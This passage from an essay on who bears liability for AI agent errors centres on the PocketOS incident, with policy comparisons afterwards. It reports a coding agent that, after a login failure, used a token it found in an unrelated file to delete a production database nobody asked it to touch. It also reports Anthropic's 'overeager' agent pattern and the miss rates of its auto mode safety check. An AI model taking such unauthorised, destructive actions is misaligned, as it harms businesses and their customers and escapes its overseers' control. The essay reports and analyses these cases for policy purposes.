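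Small developers are harder to hold liable because a start-up cannot pay a million-dollar claim, and unlimited liability might close it without compensating anyone. A strict rule might leave customers with only large companies, which could absorb the risk. Someone who publishes an open-source agent for free has no revenue to pay claims from and may never learn who uses it. The business that deploys the agent is usually better placed to test, limit and insure it. Europe's new product liability law already exempts non-commercial open-source software, but that exemption does not cover a business that sells a service built on it.

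### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published a first-hand account of the deletion there in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, an employee of the firm's cloud host, Railway, published another in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both had something to defend, and Crane had already contacted lawyers. Neither Cursor, which makes the coding tool, nor Anthropic, which makes the model it was running, had issued a statement by the time the data was recovered, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. The case against Cursor therefore rests largely on Crane's account.

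The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 April (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), it was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When its credentials didn't work, it found the token in an unrelated file and told Railway to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database.

The next morning, car rental firms had customers at the counter but no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway recovered the missing data on the Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane.

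Many people online blamed Crane. The headline of Baba Aissa (2026), *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), quotes one of them. PocketOS could have kept a recent copy of its database with another company, which is ordinary practice and fairly cheap. It could also have kept the token off a machine that an agent could search. Crane answers that he created the token only to manage web domains, and that Railway did not warn him that the token could also delete data.

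Abdelwahab partly concedes the point. He writes that Railway offered narrower tokens but that its token-creation flow did not make clear which to choose, and that the easiest route produced one with access to the whole account. Even a narrower token might not have been enough, because most of the types he lists limit where a token works rather than what it can do. A token for managing the live system's domains might still have been able to delete that system's data.

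Cursor's software could have stopped the command before it ran. According to Crane, Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions, and both its built-in instructions and PocketOS's own rules should have prevented the deletion. The rule he quotes forbids destructive "git" commands, which act on a code repository, so it may not have covered a request to delete a storage volume. But nobody had asked for a deletion, and a tool could reasonably block one, or ask first, when the agent is using a password it found by chance, though this would cause some unnecessary interruptions.

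Anthropic knew about this tendency in general. Its account of how it built auto mode describes "overeager" agents that use a credential they find or delete something in their way, and says the system card for Opus 4.6 had documented the pattern. Anthropic could try to train the tendency out, which would help every customer but would be expensive and might not work. It could not easily know what a particular Railway token could do.

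Railway received a valid deletion request and could not tell whether a person wanted it, but it did not need to know that to delay the deletion. Its dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours in case the customer had made a mistake, while the interface that programs use deleted them at once. Another customer had lost a production volume on 13 April after deleting the wrong one. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Within days of the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made by programs, which it announced on 1 May (Railway, 2026).

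| Party | What it could have done | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Keep a recent backup elsewhere and store tokens more carefully | Modest, but every customer has to do it separately |
| Cursor | Block the command or ask first | Some false alarms |
| Anthropic | Make the model less inclined to exceed its instructions | High, with an uncertain result |
| Railway | Hold deletions for 48 hours and issue narrower tokens | Two days' storage, and work on a feature it had already built |

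Railway could probably have prevented this loss most easily. One change protected all its customers, and it works equally well against mistakes by a careless person or an overeager agent. Abdelwahab argues in defence that automated scripts had always relied on the system to do what an authorised caller asked. That explains the old design, but it isn't a strong argument against an undo period.

The answer is easier to see in hindsight. Before the accident, Railway had many possible improvements to choose from, although the loss on 13 April was a fairly clear warning. A delay would also not have helped if the agent had published the customer records instead of deleting them, and Cursor would have been better placed to act on that kind of error. Railway's position does not excuse PocketOS for the missing backup. PocketOS was a customer of three larger companies, but it was also a provider to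 many smaller rental firms, which relied on it and could not have made a backup themselves.

Crane treated the agent's written explanation of the rules it had broken as a confession. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that an agent reconstructs such accounts afterwards, and that regulators should rely instead on records that the surrounding software captures. Railway's log of the request is better evidence than the agent's explanation. The paper also favours strict liability for the humans who configure the agent. At PocketOS that might mean Crane, who wrote the project rules, so a proposal meant to eliminate the moral crumple zone could put a small customer back in it.

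### When the provider does the checking

Anthropic has since taken over much of the checking in its own coding tool, Claude Code. A feature called auto mode checks actions automatically instead of asking the user about each one, letting safe actions through and blocking risky ones. If it blocks three in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. In an October update, Anthropic said it would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week.

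The check is meant to catch errors like the one at PocketOS. Anthropic's examples include an agent that hits a login error and searches files for other tokens. In an early test, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions but missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It might have done better at PocketOS, where nobody had asked for anything to be deleted.

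The change probably makes most users safer, since Anthropic's testers caught so few dangerous commands. It may not help the minority who review every action properly. In the same early account, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for them. They can still choose manual approval, but they have to know that it suits them better.

The provider now does the checking, but users still bear the liability. Under the consumer terms of October 2025, users are responsible for all of Claude's actions. The auto mode announcement neither offers to pay for anything the check misses nor gives Anthropic a contractual duty to catch errors. American law sometimes requires a person who takes on a protective task to do it with reasonable care, but that rule mainly covers physical harm, so it would be little help to someone who lost a database.

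Some of the duty also stays with the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is sensible when the user knows a change like that is coming. Crane's agent was doing a routine task in a test environment, so he would have had no reason to follow the advice until the database was gone.

There is a reasonable case for Anthropic to accept some liability now. It chooses the check, sees what it blocks and can improve it for everyone. It has also measured how often the check fails, which a company needs to know to price a guarantee. A limited guarantee might cover deletions the user never requested, up to a fixed sum, but exclude sessions in which she had turned the check off. Anthropic could object that it doesn't control how customers store passwords or backups. The guarantee could require a recent backup, though the user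 would then have one more thing to check.

### Laws, guarantees and insurance

The EU's AI Act divides oversight between providers and deployers. Under Article 14, providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including by understanding their limits, overriding them and stopping them. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. The deployer's duty remains in the July 2026 version of the law, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces.

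These duties do not apply yet. As amended in 2026, the European Parliament's *AI Act* applies them from 2 December 2027 to uses it lists as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the standards planned for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

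Article 26 comes close to the principle that a duty requires the ability to perform it. But it would not have helped PocketOS or the building firm, because the high-risk list includes neither repairing software nor paying invoices. A consumer using an agent at home is not a deployer, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. Companies can also comply on paper. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it proves oversight. The Act enforces its rules with fines but leaves compensation to other laws.

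Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It covers agents in general rather than a list of high-risk uses. Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's access in advance, decide which actions need human approval, and check over time whether that approval still works. The last step matters because human oversight can fail. Organisations should also give users the information and training to use agents responsibly. Because the framework is voluntary, a company that ignores it faces no penalty under it, and an injured customer gains no new claim.

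A provider's guarantee does more for the customer because she can enforce it. Its value depends on the exclusions and on whether the provider can pay. Insurance helps ensure that the provider can pay. An insurer can also demand precautions, such as separate backups or a limit on payments, before it sells a policy, and charge more to companies whose agents cause more claims.

Insurers are wary of AI risks, however. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An ordinary business liability policy often covers libel, so it might protect the building firm if its agent wrongly accused a supplier of fraud by email, but a broad AI exclusion could remove that protection. Even without the exclusion, the policy probably wouldn't cover the duplicate payment, because it covers injury and damage to others rather than the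 firm's own financial mistakes. A business that assumes its agent is covered should therefore read both the exclusions and the basic terms.

| Approach | Who has to check | Does it help them to check? | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The deployer's appointed staff, for high-risk systems | Yes, through duties on the provider and deployer | Other laws decide |
| Singapore's framework | The organisation and its users | Yes, if the organisation follows it | Other laws decide |
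| Provider guarantee | Whoever its conditions name | Not by itself | The provider, up to the limit |
| Insurance | The same people as before, plus any precautions the insurer requires | Only through those precautions | The insurer, unless an exclusion applies |

The approaches can be combined. The law could require a provider to make its agent checkable, a guarantee could cover the errors that users still couldn't find, and an insurer could back the guarantee. A small provider might manage this more easily than unlimited liability, if insurers will sell it a policy it can afford.

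### What would a responsibility label state?

Before using a product, a buyer needs to know how it divides the duty. A short label could show this if it were specific enough. The example below uses invented figures for an imaginary version of the invoice agent.

| Item | What the label would state |
|---|---|
| Actions covered | Paying supplier invoices of up to $2,000 without approval |
| Errors the provider must catch | Duplicate invoices, misread amounts and changed bank details |
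| Errors the user must catch | Payments on disputed bills or unfinished work |
| What the user sees, and when | The invoice and purchase order, 48 hours before payment |
| Measured performance | The software caught 93 of 100 planted errors of its kind; typical users caught 60 of 100 of theirs |
| False alarms | Four in every 1,000 correct payments |
| Time the user needs | About one hour a month for 200 payments |
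| Who pays for a missed error | The provider, after the first $200, up to $10,000 a year |
| Conditions | The user reports the error within 60 days |
| Valid for | Version 3.2 and the contract of 1 December 2026 |

Most of this information would be new to buyers. The performance figures would be the most expensive to produce, because someone would have to plant errors and recruit ordinary users to look for them. A small provider might share the cost through an industry test. For a product that only renames photographs, two lines would probably be enough.

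A company could still make such a label misleading. It could plant obvious errors in the test, or recruit accountants to represent ordinary users. It could define "duplicate" as two invoices with the same number, which would exclude a bill that a supplier sent again under a new number. It could label its safest mode and then encourage customers to switch to another. It could make the user responsible for anything "unusual", a word broad enough to cover almost every mistake.

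An independent tester could choose the errors and the users, and a regulator could require a new label whenever the software or the contract changed. The most important safeguard would be making the label part of the contract and having it override any conflicting terms. Otherwise a provider could promise on the label to catch duplicates and disclaim that promise elsewhere in the contract. Crane says he had relied on Cursor's advertised guardrails, but the advertising did not specify who would pay if they failed.
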